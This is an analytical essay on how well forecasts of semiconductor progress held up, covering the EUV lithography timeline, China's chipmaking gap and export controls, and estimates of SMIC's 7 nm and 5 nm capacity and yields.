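The success of the older technology delayed EUV by making it less urgent, as VerWey notes, and by raising the standard it had to meet. EUV LLC first aimed at the 130 nm generation, but by the time the machines were ready, they had to be worth buying for 7 nm chips. A forecaster could therefore have been roughly right about the progress of EUV research and still wrong about EUV's use, because engineers elsewhere had improved the older technology.

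Experts also misjudged which technology would replace optical lithography. In 1997 a task force of SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' consortium, ranked EUV as the fourth most likely successor, behind X-ray proximity lithography, electron projection and ion projection. None of those three made it into high-volume chip production.

X-ray lithography had the longest history. IBM had dedicated a particle accelerator to it, and NTT, the Japanese telephone company, had worked on it for years. In this method, X-rays cast the shadow of a mask held a few microns above the wafer. Their very short wavelength gives excellent resolution, but no lens shrinks the image, so the pattern on the mask has to be as small as the pattern on the chip. Both companies eventually decided that they couldn't solve the mask problems. Electron and ion beams also printed fine patterns but were too slow. The ranking probably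 reflected how far each method had come in the laboratory, which was a poor guide to how many wafers an hour it would eventually process. Lars Liebmann of IBM once said that EUV was less advanced than X-ray lithography had been when his company gave up on it.

### Why Nikon and Canon never sold a production machine

Nikon and Canon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s. Japan also had a head start in EUV, since Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT had projected the first EUV images there in the mid-1980s. Nikon and Canon, like ASML, promised customers production-ready EUV machines by 2009. Canon had decided to abandon EUV by that year, and Nikon stopped developing EUV machines in 2011.

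Canon invested heavily in X-ray lithography until 2001, and Nikon worked on electron projection alongside EUV until 2005. These were reasonable choices, since SEMATECH had ranked the two technologies highest, but they took money and engineers away from EUV. ASML also worked on electron projection, through a joint venture that it closed in early 2001.

American policy also favoured ASML. The US government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese lithography companies. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build an American factory and to buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. Joining gave it access to the work of more than 100 researchers at the national laboratories. The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that excluding the Japanese firms had prevented real competition in EUV machines. ASML also bought Silicon Valley Group, which had long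 supplied Intel.

These advantages can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese companies stayed close for several years. Their government supported its own EUV programme, and Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep the company committed to EUV. In 2007 Nikon reported that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and to Selete, a Japanese research venture. ASML had shipped its first two demonstration machines only a year before. Anyone who compared prototypes then would have forecast a close race.

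The costs after the prototype were probably decisive. In 2001 ASML and Nikon quoted prices of $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine, but ASML's pre-production model of 2010 cost $120 million. Even ASML ran short of cash. In 2012 its three largest customers agreed to put in $6 billion, $4 billion of it from Intel, in return for shares and further EUV development. ASML then offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, the American company that made its light source. ASML could ask for help on that scale as the only remaining supplier, a chance Nikon never had because it had left the year before.

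Nikon's decision looks like a mistake only in hindsight. By 2011 the industry had already missed five or six of its own forecast dates for EUV, and the best light sources had less than a tenth of the power needed. No chipmaker used EUV in production until 2019.

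## China with access to foreign machines, 1986 to 2019

By 2002 China had cut its lag in chipmaking from 7–10 years to 2 years or less, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (2002). If that trend had continued, China would have drawn level almost immediately. Instead, the gap widened to about two generations and stayed there until 2019, although Chinese companies could buy most of the machines that the leaders used.

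### The gap in 2002

GAO's staff spoke to more than 170 people in companies, universities and governments. They toured factories in Shanghai and Tianjin and met the managers of most of China's newest chipmakers. They measured the gap by feature size in microns (1 micron is 1,000 nm) and counted each reduction of about 28% as one generation. The last column applies that definition of a generation to GAO's figures.

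| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

China fell further behind until the mid-1990s, then gained more than five generations in about seven years. Foreign companies brought most of that improvement. Of China's eight newest large factories, five were joint ventures with foreign chipmakers and three were wholly foreign-owned. The most advanced was SMIC, which a Taiwanese veteran of Texas Instruments founded in 2000.

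The final pair of figures is the weakest. The Defense Department cited a November 2001 press release that put SMIC at 0.25 micron, which would have left China two generations behind. It also said that SMIC and two other new factories had produced almost nothing that year. GAO kept its figure of 0.18 micron, which put China one generation behind, partly on the word of SMIC's president. An expert at the Naval Research Laboratory thought that 0.18 micron was still the best commercial production anywhere in 2001. If so, SMIC's process would have been level with the leaders by GAO's figure.

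GAO counted what machines could do as well as what factories sold. Engineers can adjust a machine to print finer features than its makers intended, but fewer of the chips then work. Chinese factories had little reason to do this, since about 87% of the country's demand was for chips with features of 0.6 micron or larger.

### Extending the line

GAO did not predict when China would catch up, but its figures invite the calculation. China reached 0.35 micron in 1999, about five years after the United States, and 0.18 micron in 2001, about two years after. If the lag was L₁ in year t₁ and L₂ in year t₂, a straight line reaches zero in the year

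t₂ + L₂ × (t₂ − t₁) / (L₁ − L₂)

This gives 2001 + 2 × 2 / 3, or early 2002.

However, GAO's dates were accurate only to within a year. It placed the American 0.35 micron figure in 1994 or 1995 and the Chinese 0.18 micron figure in 2001 or 2002. If the later date is right in both cases, the lag fell from four years in 1999 to three in 2002, and the line reaches zero in 2011. A one-year uncertainty in two dates therefore moves the forecast by nine years.

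The Defense Department extended the trend in its own version of the figures and projected that China would catch up in 2008. It noted that this agreed with Cliff's *The military potential of China's commercial technology* (2001), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force. The study estimated that China was six to eight years behind and might catch up in about 2008. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study relied on secondary sources with data from 1997.

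### What happened next

GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, repeated its assessment in 2008 and estimated that China was still about one generation, or one to two years, behind (*Export Controls*, 2008). SMIC could make 65 nm chips, while American companies were making 45 nm chips. But in 2006 about 82% of China's capacity was four to seven generations behind the leading edge, and only about 7% of the chips it made were within one generation.

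Even this was too favourable to China, because "could make" again fell short of volume production. SMIC said it began mass-producing 65 nm chips in the third quarter of 2009, a year after GAO had counted it as capable of making them. By then Intel was about to start production at 32 nm.

The table compares China's dates with those of Intel and TSMC. The 28 nm date is the quarter in which SMIC first booked revenue from the process, an amount it called minor. The 14 nm date comes from AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips*, and Intel's 65 nm date follows from its two-year schedule.

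| Process | Intel | TSMC | China | Years behind Intel | Years behind TSMC | Generations behind the leader at the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | by 2000 | 2001 or 2002 | 2 to 3 | about 2 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | – | third quarter of 2009 | 4 | – | 2 |
| 28 nm (32 nm at Intel) | 2009 | 2011–12 | third quarter of 2015 | 6 | 3 to 4 | 2 |
| 14 nm (16 nm at TSMC) | 2014 | third quarter of 2015 | fourth quarter of 2019 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

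All three dates for parity were wrong. In late 2026, SMIC still sells 7 nm-class chips while the leaders sell 2 nm-class ones, so the 2008 date was at least 18 years too early and the 2002 date at least 24.

From 2009 onwards, SMIC's own production dates put it about four years behind TSMC and up to six behind Intel. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, says it stayed only one to two years behind the leading companies, which may be fair for its first few years.

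### Two forecasts from 2004

According to Semiconductor Digest's *China is catching up to leading-edge technology* (2004), the market research firm iSuppli put Chinese technology two generations behind the leaders and expected the gap to keep shrinking slowly, to one generation. The article gives two dates for this, 2005 and 2007.

The later date is easier to check. At the end of 2007, Intel was producing at 45 nm, TSMC at 65 nm and SMIC at 90 nm. The forecast was right if "leading edge" meant the best foundry, and one generation too optimistic if it meant the best chipmaker. It was a good forecast for three years ahead, but it did not cover the period after 2007, when the gap stopped closing.

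iSuppli also identified what progress would depend on. No Chinese company had both the advanced technology and the strong market position needed to run the newest kind of factory, so the country would have to look to foreign partners. The speed of its progress would depend on how readily international companies placed orders with Chinese foundries.

Michael Pecht, an engineer at the University of Maryland, was much bolder in *How China is closing the semiconductor technology gap* (2004). He described China as "current with the state-of-the-art" and predicted that its companies would soon be producing the world's leading chips. "Soon" is vague, but it can't reasonably mean 15 years, and SMIC started making 14 nm chips only in 2019, five years after Intel. His description of China in 2004 was also doubtful, since iSuppli put the country two generations behind that year. The paper wasn't independent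 support for GAO's findings either, because the director of an electronics centre at Pecht's university had supplied some of GAO's data.

### Why China stopped gaining

A company making chips on equipment from the early 1980s can advance several generations at once by buying a modern factory. China did this in the late 1990s, and its best feature size fell by a factor of about 17 in seven years. It could make such a jump only once, but the straight line extrapolated it as a steady rate of progress. Afterwards, Chinese companies had to develop or license each new process as fast as the leaders did just to keep the gap constant.

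The joint venture between the Japanese chipmaker NEC and Huahong, a Chinese state company, shows that such a jump could bring little lasting benefit. In the late 1990s NEC copied the layout of one of its existing plants and staffed the new factory mostly with Japanese engineers. The factory started producing memory chips on time, unlike an earlier state project that had taken eight years and produced outdated chips. But Chinese engineers learned little from running someone else's process, VerWey explains, and when memory prices fell, the venture lost 700 million yuan in a year. Samsung had also bought almost all its machines abroad, but its own engineers learned to develop the next process and its owners kept investing through the slump.

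SMIC was better than Huahong at absorbing foreign technology, and it recruited experienced engineers from the United States, Taiwan and Singapore. But it still needed outside help to move from one generation to the next. It obtained memory technology from the German company Infineon in 2006 and licensed IBM's 45 nm process in December 2007, the year Intel began production at 45 nm. Three years later, SMIC's newest process in volume production was 65 nm, and it was still working with the chip designer ARM on the standard circuit designs that customers would need for 40 nm.

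Access to a process was not enough to put it into production. Intel introduced the metal-gate transistor in 2007, but SMIC's version was not ready for customers until early 2016.

Customers were scarce as well. In 2004 Chinese chip designers were still working at 0.25 micron and above. SMIC shipped just over 10,000 wafers of 65 nm chips between the third quarter of 2009 and the end of 2010, or roughly 700 a month, though its factories had been planned for tens of thousands. A foundry improves its yield by running wafers and correcting faults, so a shortage of orders slows its learning as well as reducing its income. TSMC, by contrast, had Apple and Qualcomm paying for each new process.

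The leading manufacturers also kept raising the cost of competing. A new factory in China cost a little over $1 billion in 2002, while TSMC's newest one in 2019 was expected to cost $16 billion. By one estimate, China's central and local governments spent about 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on chips during each five-year plan before 2014. TSMC alone invested about $40 billion between 2009 and 2014. According to the Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023), China advanced quickly but its competitors advanced faster, and each generation of chip technology was harder to enter than the last.

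Chipmakers elsewhere were giving up on leading-edge manufacturing for the same reasons. ExtremeTech's *Chinese Foundry SMIC Begins 14nm Production* (2019) counted at least 28 companies with 180 nm processes when that was the leading edge, but only three still competing at the newest generation in 2019. As other companies dropped out, SMIC rose in the rankings even though its lag in years grew, so an analyst who looked only at its rank would have thought it was catching up.

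How China spent its money mattered too. According to a companion paper by VerWey, state funds overlapped, inflated the value of their investments and often failed to sustain them. Fuller (2019), in *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, found that state-owned companies had mostly failed to advance technologically despite strong government backing. Only "hybrid" firms, which operated in China with foreign ownership and finance, made substantial progress. SMIC fits that description. Fuller concluded that China had little prospect of reaching the frontier while it continued to favour state companies.

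Another explanation is the nature of the industry. *Role of Science and Technology Institutions in Limited Catch-up* argues that chip technology changes often, that each advance builds on earlier ones, and that a single world market for standard chips leaves newcomers no cheap segment to start in. These obstacles make catching up difficult, but Samsung overcame all of them in memory chips, so they don't explain why one latecomer succeeded and another did not.

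### Did American export controls hold China back?

From 2009 to 2019 China stayed about two generations behind the leading edge, in line with an earlier American goal. In March 2001 the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration and a senior Pentagon official told GAO that the government used export licences to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind.

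No regulation mentioned this aim, and three departments denied that it was policy when GAO reported it. But the Commerce Department acknowledged in its detailed comments that it limited "certain exports" in this way, though it had sometimes approved better equipment for American-owned factories in China. In January 2002 the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association testified that the practice was failing because Chinese companies could buy the equipment elsewhere.

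The evidence from that time supports him. Between 1997 and 2000, the US government reviewed licence applications for nearly $1.6 billion of chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and refused only about half a percent by value. It attached conditions to the licences it granted, but its officials had gone five years without checking how Chinese buyers used any of the equipment.

Other countries did not share the American concern about selling chipmaking machines to China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinated export controls among 33 countries, gave no member a veto over another's sales. After Washington stopped the American company Emcore from selling a deposition machine to a Chinese research institute in 1998, the institute bought a similar one from Aixtron of Germany. In 2001 SMIC grew tired of waiting for Washington to license the sale of an American machine that makes lithography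 masks and bought a Swedish one. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced American model.

Controls did not tighten in the following years. The Commerce Department approved 1,466 licences for equipment and materials between 2002 and 2007, then began letting selected Chinese companies import some items without a licence. IBM's sale of its 45 nm process is especially hard to reconcile with an effective two-generation limit.

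The State Department objected that China would have obtained better equipment sooner without export controls. That is probably true, and SMIC told investors that delays in export licences could harm its business. But SMIC took years to use technology it had already bought legally, so controls were probably a minor cause of the lag in this period. Problems with process development, customers and capital better explain the two-generation gap after 2009.

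### China's target for 14 nm

In June 2014 the Chinese government published guidelines for the chip industry that called for production at 16 or 14 nm by 2020. It also set up a national investment fund, which was meant to raise about $150 billion together with provincial and city funds.

SMIC met the target about a year early. It started volume production at 14 nm in 2019 and expected its first revenue from it in the fourth quarter. By the end of 2020 it had also installed a respectable capacity of 15,000 wafers on its FinFET lines (the industry normally quotes capacity per month).

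A Chinese company could meet the target of producing 14 nm chips by 2020 without catching up to Intel. Intel had begun producing them in 2014, six years before the deadline, and SMIC had been about six years behind Intel at the previous generation.

A roadmap the Chinese government issued in October 2015 called for the country's chip design and manufacturing to be one to two generations behind the leaders by 2020, and for the main parts of the industry to reach advanced international levels by 2030. At the end of 2019, SMIC's 14 nm process was two generations behind TSMC's 7 nm, just within the 2020 range. TSMC started 5 nm production in 2020, which put SMIC's process three generations behind. SMIC's process therefore met the earlier target, which was fixed, but by the end of 2020 it missed the roadmap's target, which moved with the leaders.

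### How to count self-sufficiency

Made in China 2025, a plan for ten manufacturing sectors that the government launched in 2015, came with better-known targets. China was to meet 40% of its own demand for chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Self-sufficiency is a simple ratio:

Self-sufficiency = domestic supply / domestic demand

Domestic supply and demand are both hard to define. Supply may mean chips from Chinese-owned factories, or from every factory in China, including those of foreign companies such as Samsung. Some counts add chips that Chinese companies design but foundries in Taiwan make. Demand may mean every chip that factories in China buy, or only those in products that stay in the country. These two measures of demand differ greatly because China assembles about 90% of the world's smartphones and exports many of them.

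Suppose buyers in China spend $100 billion a year on chips, and half of them leave the country inside exported products. Chinese-owned factories make $10 billion worth of chips, foreign-owned factories in China make another $10 billion, and factories abroad make $12 billion worth designed by Chinese companies.

| Domestic supply | Domestic demand | Self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned factories, $10 billion | All chips bought in China, $100 billion | 10% |
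| All factories in China, $20 billion | All chips bought in China, $100 billion | 20% |
| Chinese-owned factories and Chinese designs made abroad, $22 billion | All chips bought in China, $100 billion | 22% |
| All factories in China, $20 billion | Chips in products that stay in China, $50 billion | 40% |

The industry meets the 2020 target by the last count but reaches only a quarter of it by the first. A government that wants to announce success can use the last count, and a company seeking protection from Chinese competition may also prefer it, while an official who wants a larger subsidy will prefer the first.

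Published estimates of demand differ just as much. American Affairs puts China at nearly a third of world chip demand, while figures that VerWey reproduces show China consuming more chips than the rest of the world combined every year since 2012. The larger figure probably includes more of the chips in goods that China exports.

China clearly missed the 2020 target of 40% if only Chinese companies count as domestic suppliers. American Affairs estimates that these companies could meet only around 10% of Chinese demand, and VerWey cites a similar figure from 2018. Counting foreign-owned factories would raise the share, but it would have to quadruple to reach the target.

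The 70% target for 2025 was even less realistic. If China buys a third of the world's chips, Chinese companies would have needed about 23% of the world market to meet it, and in the late 2010s they had less than 5%. SMIC had only about 5% of world foundry revenue in 2025, so China very probably missed this target as well, at least by the narrow count. Many people in the industry had expected this. In early 2019 AnandTech's *SMIC To Start 14nm Mass Production in H1 2019* predicted that foreign companies would make most of the chips produced in China in 2025.

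The ratio would be higher if it counted chips by number rather than by value, because Chinese factories mostly make older, cheaper types. Either way, it leaves out the equipment used to make them. GAO reported that foreign suppliers received nearly 97% of Chinese chipmakers' equipment spending in 2006. Yet a chip from SMIC counted as fully domestic. China could have reached 70% on any of these measures and still have needed foreign governments' permission for its factories to buy machines and spare parts.

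## Forecasts of China's most advanced chips under export controls, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, foreign governments began to withhold that permission. Forecasts about SMIC then depended on how far it could get with the machines it already owned and those it could still buy. Pessimists underestimated its progress to 7 nm chips, which it was selling by July 2022. Some optimists expected it to have a 5 nm process as early as 2024, but it still had no true 5 nm equivalent in late 2026.

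### What governments restricted

| Date | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | American pressure stops SMIC's first EUV machine. Washington puts Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company, on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence | TSMC can still make Huawei's chips |
| May and August 2020 | Washington stops companies anywhere from using American technology to make chips for Huawei | Huawei has months to stockpile chips |
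| December 2020 | Washington adds SMIC to the list and says it will refuse equipment "uniquely required" for 10 nm and below | Nearly all such equipment also works at 14 nm |
| October 2022 | Washington cuts off American supplies and staff from Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16/14 nm or below | Dutch, Japanese and Korean companies can still sell |
| July and September 2023 | Japanese and then Dutch licensing rules take effect | ASML can finish licensed deliveries until January 2024 and still sell older immersion models |
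| October 2023 | Washington revises its equipment rules | – |
| 2025 | Washington broadly restricts chip-design software | It lifts the new restrictions within two months |

The early steps did little to stop SMIC from buying machines. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its 14 nm equipment for the next generations. Almost nothing except EUV was therefore "uniquely required" for 10 nm. Exporters pointed this out in their licence applications, and between November 2020 and April 2021 the US government approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers.

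American policy had long aimed to keep China a steady distance behind. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a new aim, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set export rules for factories that made advanced memory, or logic chips that were at 16/14 nm or below or used three-dimensional transistors. JD Supra, a legal publisher, noted that the licence requirement for these factories covered even ordinary goods that normally needed no licence.

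Japan announced its own export rules in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. Chinese buyers stocked up before the rules took full effect, importing $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the 2023 equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

### What analysts expected in October 2022

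CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that month, called the rules a devastating blow and described them as an attempt to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level and put SMIC's 14 nm line out of business. It warned that without American spare parts and support staff, China's most advanced factories might have to slow down or stop, and that even if they survived, there were unlikely to be more of them soon. It also noted that China had been buying far more equipment than it needed, and that the consequences were unclear.

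SMIC was still delivering 14 nm chips in June 2023, and two months later a phone with an improved 7 nm chip went on sale. Forecasters had misjudged what was feasible for SMIC. It could run its factories without normal American support, partly because it had stockpiled machines and probably parts, and Korean companies supplied spare parts and maintenance. Industry sources also told CSIS that SMIC bought American equipment through shell companies, though nobody had proved this.

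The 2022 paper also understated how advanced SMIC already was. It said that SMIC had only reached mass production at 14 nm that year, but SMIC had started in 2019 and was already selling 7 nm chips. The paper's expectation that other factories would not follow was more accurate. STEEL Team and colleagues did not report until June 2026 that SMIC was licensing its newer 7 nm processes to the Hua Hong group, at the government's direction.

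### SMIC's first 7 nm chips

In 2022 TechInsights took apart a bitcoin-mining machine and found a chip that SMIC had apparently made with 7 nm technology (*SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*). SMIC calls this process N+1. According to CSIS, SMIC may have started selling such chips as early as July 2021, only seven months after the US government tried to stop its progress at 10 nm.

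It was debatable whether the chip deserved the 7 nm label. Scotten Jones pointed out in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022) that the chip's gates and a key wiring layer had the same spacing as those in TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its fins were further apart. Mining chips are also relatively easy to make because they need little dense memory. Although the chip was a commercial product, it was weak evidence that SMIC could make a modern phone processor.

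That evidence came on 29 August 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC had made the phone's processor with its N+2 process, which Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, judged to be a true 7 nm process based on its density. TSMC had begun 7 nm production in 2018, so SMIC was three to four years behind if the mining chip counts, or five if only the phone's processor does, compared with four years at 14 nm.

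### Why 7 nm without EUV was foreseeable

The best immersion machines can print lines and gaps as narrow as 36 nm in one exposure, so a pattern can repeat every 72 nm at best, and about every 80 nm in practice. Double patterning halves that distance and quadruple patterning quarters it. In the usual method, engineers print a line, coat both its sides and remove the original, which leaves two thin walls. They repeat the process on those walls to get four.

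On both N+3 and TSMC's comparable 6 nm process, the wires in a key layer repeat every 40 nm, which double patterning can achieve. Production experience also supported this, because TSMC had used ASML's NXT:1980i immersion machine to raise its 7 nm output to more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yield. According to Patel and colleagues, China could still import that machine and its improved versions in September 2023.

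SMIC's intentions were also public. It had been working on N+2 since early 2020, and that June a Chinese broker reported that it planned to make 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. TSMC had reached 7 nm in 2018, and SMIC usually lagged by about four years, so a forecaster in 2020 could have predicted that SMIC would get there in 2022, which was after the mining chip appeared and before the phone did.

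Yet the phone surprised many people in Washington. In *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale*, van Gerven rightly wrote that it shouldn't have, since multipatterning could reach 7 nm and China had only recently lost access to the necessary equipment. But the physical feasibility of 7 nm did not determine how many good chips SMIC would get from each wafer, or how many wafers it could make.

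### What multipatterning costs

Patel and colleagues assumed 60 lithography steps per wafer on SMIC's 7 nm process, and 165 steps an hour for each immersion machine, half of ASML's best figure. They had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm factory would have 15 such machines by mid-2024. Over a 30-day month of 720 hours, this gives

15 × 165 × 720 / 60 = 29,700 wafers

This matches their forecast that SMIC would reach 30,000 wafers a month a few quarters later. But the calculation assumes that the machines never stop. If they print 70% of the time, the factory makes about 20,800 wafers a month.

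Patel and colleagues estimated that the extra steps in a 5 nm process without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Since lithography is only about 30% of the cost of a wafer, the whole wafer would cost roughly 20% more.

Defective chips usually add more to the cost than the extra steps do. CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's 7 nm yield at about 50% in 2023, while TSMC had reached 76% in 2017. If their wafers cost the same, each good SMIC chip cost about 1.5 times as much. The consultant Sam Wang later estimated a yield of 36% for a Huawei phone processor on a 5 nm-class process. If the extra steps made SMIC's wafers cost 1.2 times as much as those of a rival with EUV and a 76% yield, each good SMIC chip would cost about 2.5 times as much (1.2 × 76 / 36).

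However, outsiders disagreed widely about SMIC's yield. Patel and colleagues had heard of about 0.14 defects per square centimetre and dismissed claims of a 10% yield as nonsense. The simplest model converts defects into yield as

Yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. For a chip of 1.4 cm², the size of Huawei's later phone processors, 0.14 defects would give a yield of 82%. But the investment bank TD Cowen later put the yield at launch below 40%, according to LaPedus, in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*. The formula leaves out chips that work but are too slow or use too much power, which may explain part of the difference.

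Yield also depends on chip size. An 8 cm² AI processor would yield only 33% at the same defect density, so any single figure for "SMIC's yield" is incomplete. Wang's estimates for the 7 nm-class process ranged from 46% for the phone processor to 25% for a large AI chip.

### Production at scale

In September 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a House hearing that her department had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". Toh quotes her calling this the only good news in *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*. She was describing the evidence her department had, so later production can't prove her wrong, and she gave no number of wafers.

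CSIS's source said SMIC had a combined 14 nm and 7 nm capacity of 35,000 wafers a month, with about a third of it, or 12,000 wafers, making 7 nm chips. At 550 phone processors per wafer and a 50% yield, 12,000 wafers a month would produce about 40 million working processors a year. Huawei expected to sell roughly 20 million phones with the chip in 2023. Output on this scale is volume production by most definitions, though TSMC's 7 nm output had been at least eight times as large.

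By mid-2025 TD Cowen estimated SMIC's 7 nm capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month, three-quarters of it for Huawei, with yields of 60% to 70%. That made the earlier doubt about scale untenable, but it also meant the forecast of 30,000 wafers was 50% too high. The estimate's closeness to the 20,800 wafers calculated above may be a coincidence, since nobody outside SMIC knows exactly how many machines it uses for 7 nm. CSIS's own forecast, 50,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm combined by the end of 2024, is harder to check because later estimates rarely cover both.

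### Forecasts of 5 nm

In April 2023 the analyst Phelix Lee called Chinese 5 nm chips "quite unlikely" for at least five years, according to Improve the News' collection *Will China produce functional 5nm chips*. Five months later, Patel and colleagues expected a "true 5nm" chip from Huawei and SMIC in 2025 or 2026 if restrictions did not change. They said such a process could fit more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, which makes their forecast unusually easy to check.

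In February 2024, the Financial Times gave the boldest date, reporting that SMIC would make 5 nm chips for Huawei's phones as early as that year. According to Tech Wire Asia (2024), SMIC was building new production lines in Shanghai for these chips, using American and Dutch equipment. *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024) questioned the report and suggested that its anonymous sources may have had an interest in how China's progress looked.

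*China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips*, by López and Mora, reported that SMIC itself aimed to mass-produce 5 nm chips by the end of 2024, but none appeared that year. In mid-2025, reports from China said that a new Huawei laptop contained SMIC's first 5 nm chip, but TechInsights examined the chip and found that it was made with the old N+2 process. TD Cowen believed that SMIC's next process was still on a pilot line, with yields below 20%.

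That process, N+3, reached customers in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030 processor of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. STEEL Team and colleagues measured its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's 6 nm process, an improved version of its 7 nm one. N+3's circuit cells are 9.5% shorter than those of SMIC's N+2 process and its gates are 9.5% closer together, which makes it about 22% denser. TSMC's density had risen by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 per generation, so the gain from N+2 to N+3 was well short of a full generation's.

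Immersion lithography becomes difficult at SMIC's lowest wiring layer. The wiring there repeats every 32.5 nm, which is below the 36 nm limit for double patterning, so SMIC almost certainly needed quadruple patterning. TSMC's 6 nm process is nearly as dense but needs only double patterning for its wiring.

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, October 2022: SMIC's advanced factories might slow or stop | Production continued and improved | Feasibility; too pessimistic |
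| Patel and colleagues, September 2023: 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm | About 20,000 in mid-2025 | Volume; too high by half |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023: true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026 | N+3 arrived in 2025 but was 13% below their density | Density; date right for the next process |
| Financial Times, February 2024: 5 nm as early as 2024 | N+3 in late 2025, no true 5 nm | Date; about one year for N+3, at least two for 5 nm |
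| Phelix Lee, April 2023: 5 nm unlikely within five years | No true 5 nm chip | None so far |

Patel and colleagues' 5 nm forecast was conditional, and Washington revised its equipment rules a month later, so strictly the forecast was neither right nor wrong. Its engineering assumptions still look too optimistic, because SMIC got its next process into a phone on time but at a lower density than forecast.

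Some insiders were more pessimistic than the press. Zhang Ping'an, a Huawei executive, said "we will not get 5nm" and that it would be very good if China could solve 7 nm. He may have been lowering expectations, but his forecast has so far been more accurate than the Financial Times report.

Prediction markets also did fairly well in the near term. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, showed a 9% chance that a Chinese company would release a chip at 5 nm or below by the end of 2024, as listed on its page *Will any Chinese semiconductor foundry have 20% or more global semiconductor market*. No such chip was released, so the Brier score is 0.09², or about 0.008. The date of that price is unclear, and a low price in December 2024 would have taken little skill. On another Manifold page, one trader gave SMIC a 20% chance of developing a 5 nm process within five years under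 sanctions. The trader seems to have written this before 2023, based on references to Intel's plans, so the five years are not quite over.

Longer-term crowd forecasts were far more confident. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production at <N nm nodes* (2023) shows a 99% chance of volume production at 5 nm or below before 2030, and 90% for 3 nm. These outcomes may depend on what SMIC calls its processes. On a related question that avoids this problem by using transistor density, the crowd gave a 76% chance that a Chinese factory would exceed 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. SMIC would need to make N+3 almost a third denser to reach that threshold, so 76% now looks much too high.

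### Chips made on imported machines

SMIC's engineers made its 7 nm chips with foreign equipment, so the chips are little evidence of what China could make without it. One TechInsights headline, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, wrongly suggests that SMIC had no western equipment. SMIC lacked only the most advanced western machines, and it prints its 7 nm chips on machines from ASML.

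In 2023 industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm factory needs. The toolmakers were improving. AMEC, which makes etching machines, had 35 types in development for memory chips below 20 nm and said that 14 of them were in mass production. The other 21 had passed laboratory tests, but an industry source thought they were at least two to five years from mass production.

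The Lowy Institute's *Are US export controls making China's chip industry more innovative?* concluded that China's advances below 10 nm depended entirely on foreign equipment and design software. The claim about software has become less true because Huawei has developed its own design tools. But no Chinese factory is known to have made 7 nm chips in volume with Chinese lithography machines. If SMIC lost access to foreign parts and service, its current output would be a poor predictor of what it could make a few years later.

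### SMIC in late 2026

SMIC's quarterly revenue reached $3 billion for the first time in spring 2026, with 93.7% of its capacity in use, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Revenue rose again to $3.19 billion in the third quarter. But *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the success of Chinese foundries in the first half of the year largely to Chinese customers buying chips made on older processes.

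SMIC could not meet demand at 7 nm. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) considered this shortage a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them.

Estimates of China's advanced chip capacity differ by at least a factor of three. Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm-class logic chips* lists an estimate of 60,000 wafers a month for late 2025, from the website FinancialContent, and a February 2026 Nikkei Asia report that put China below 20,000. The Nikkei figure is closer to TD Cowen's and fits better with the shortage. Nikkei also reported a target of 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years. Reaching it in two years would require China to more than double its output each year.

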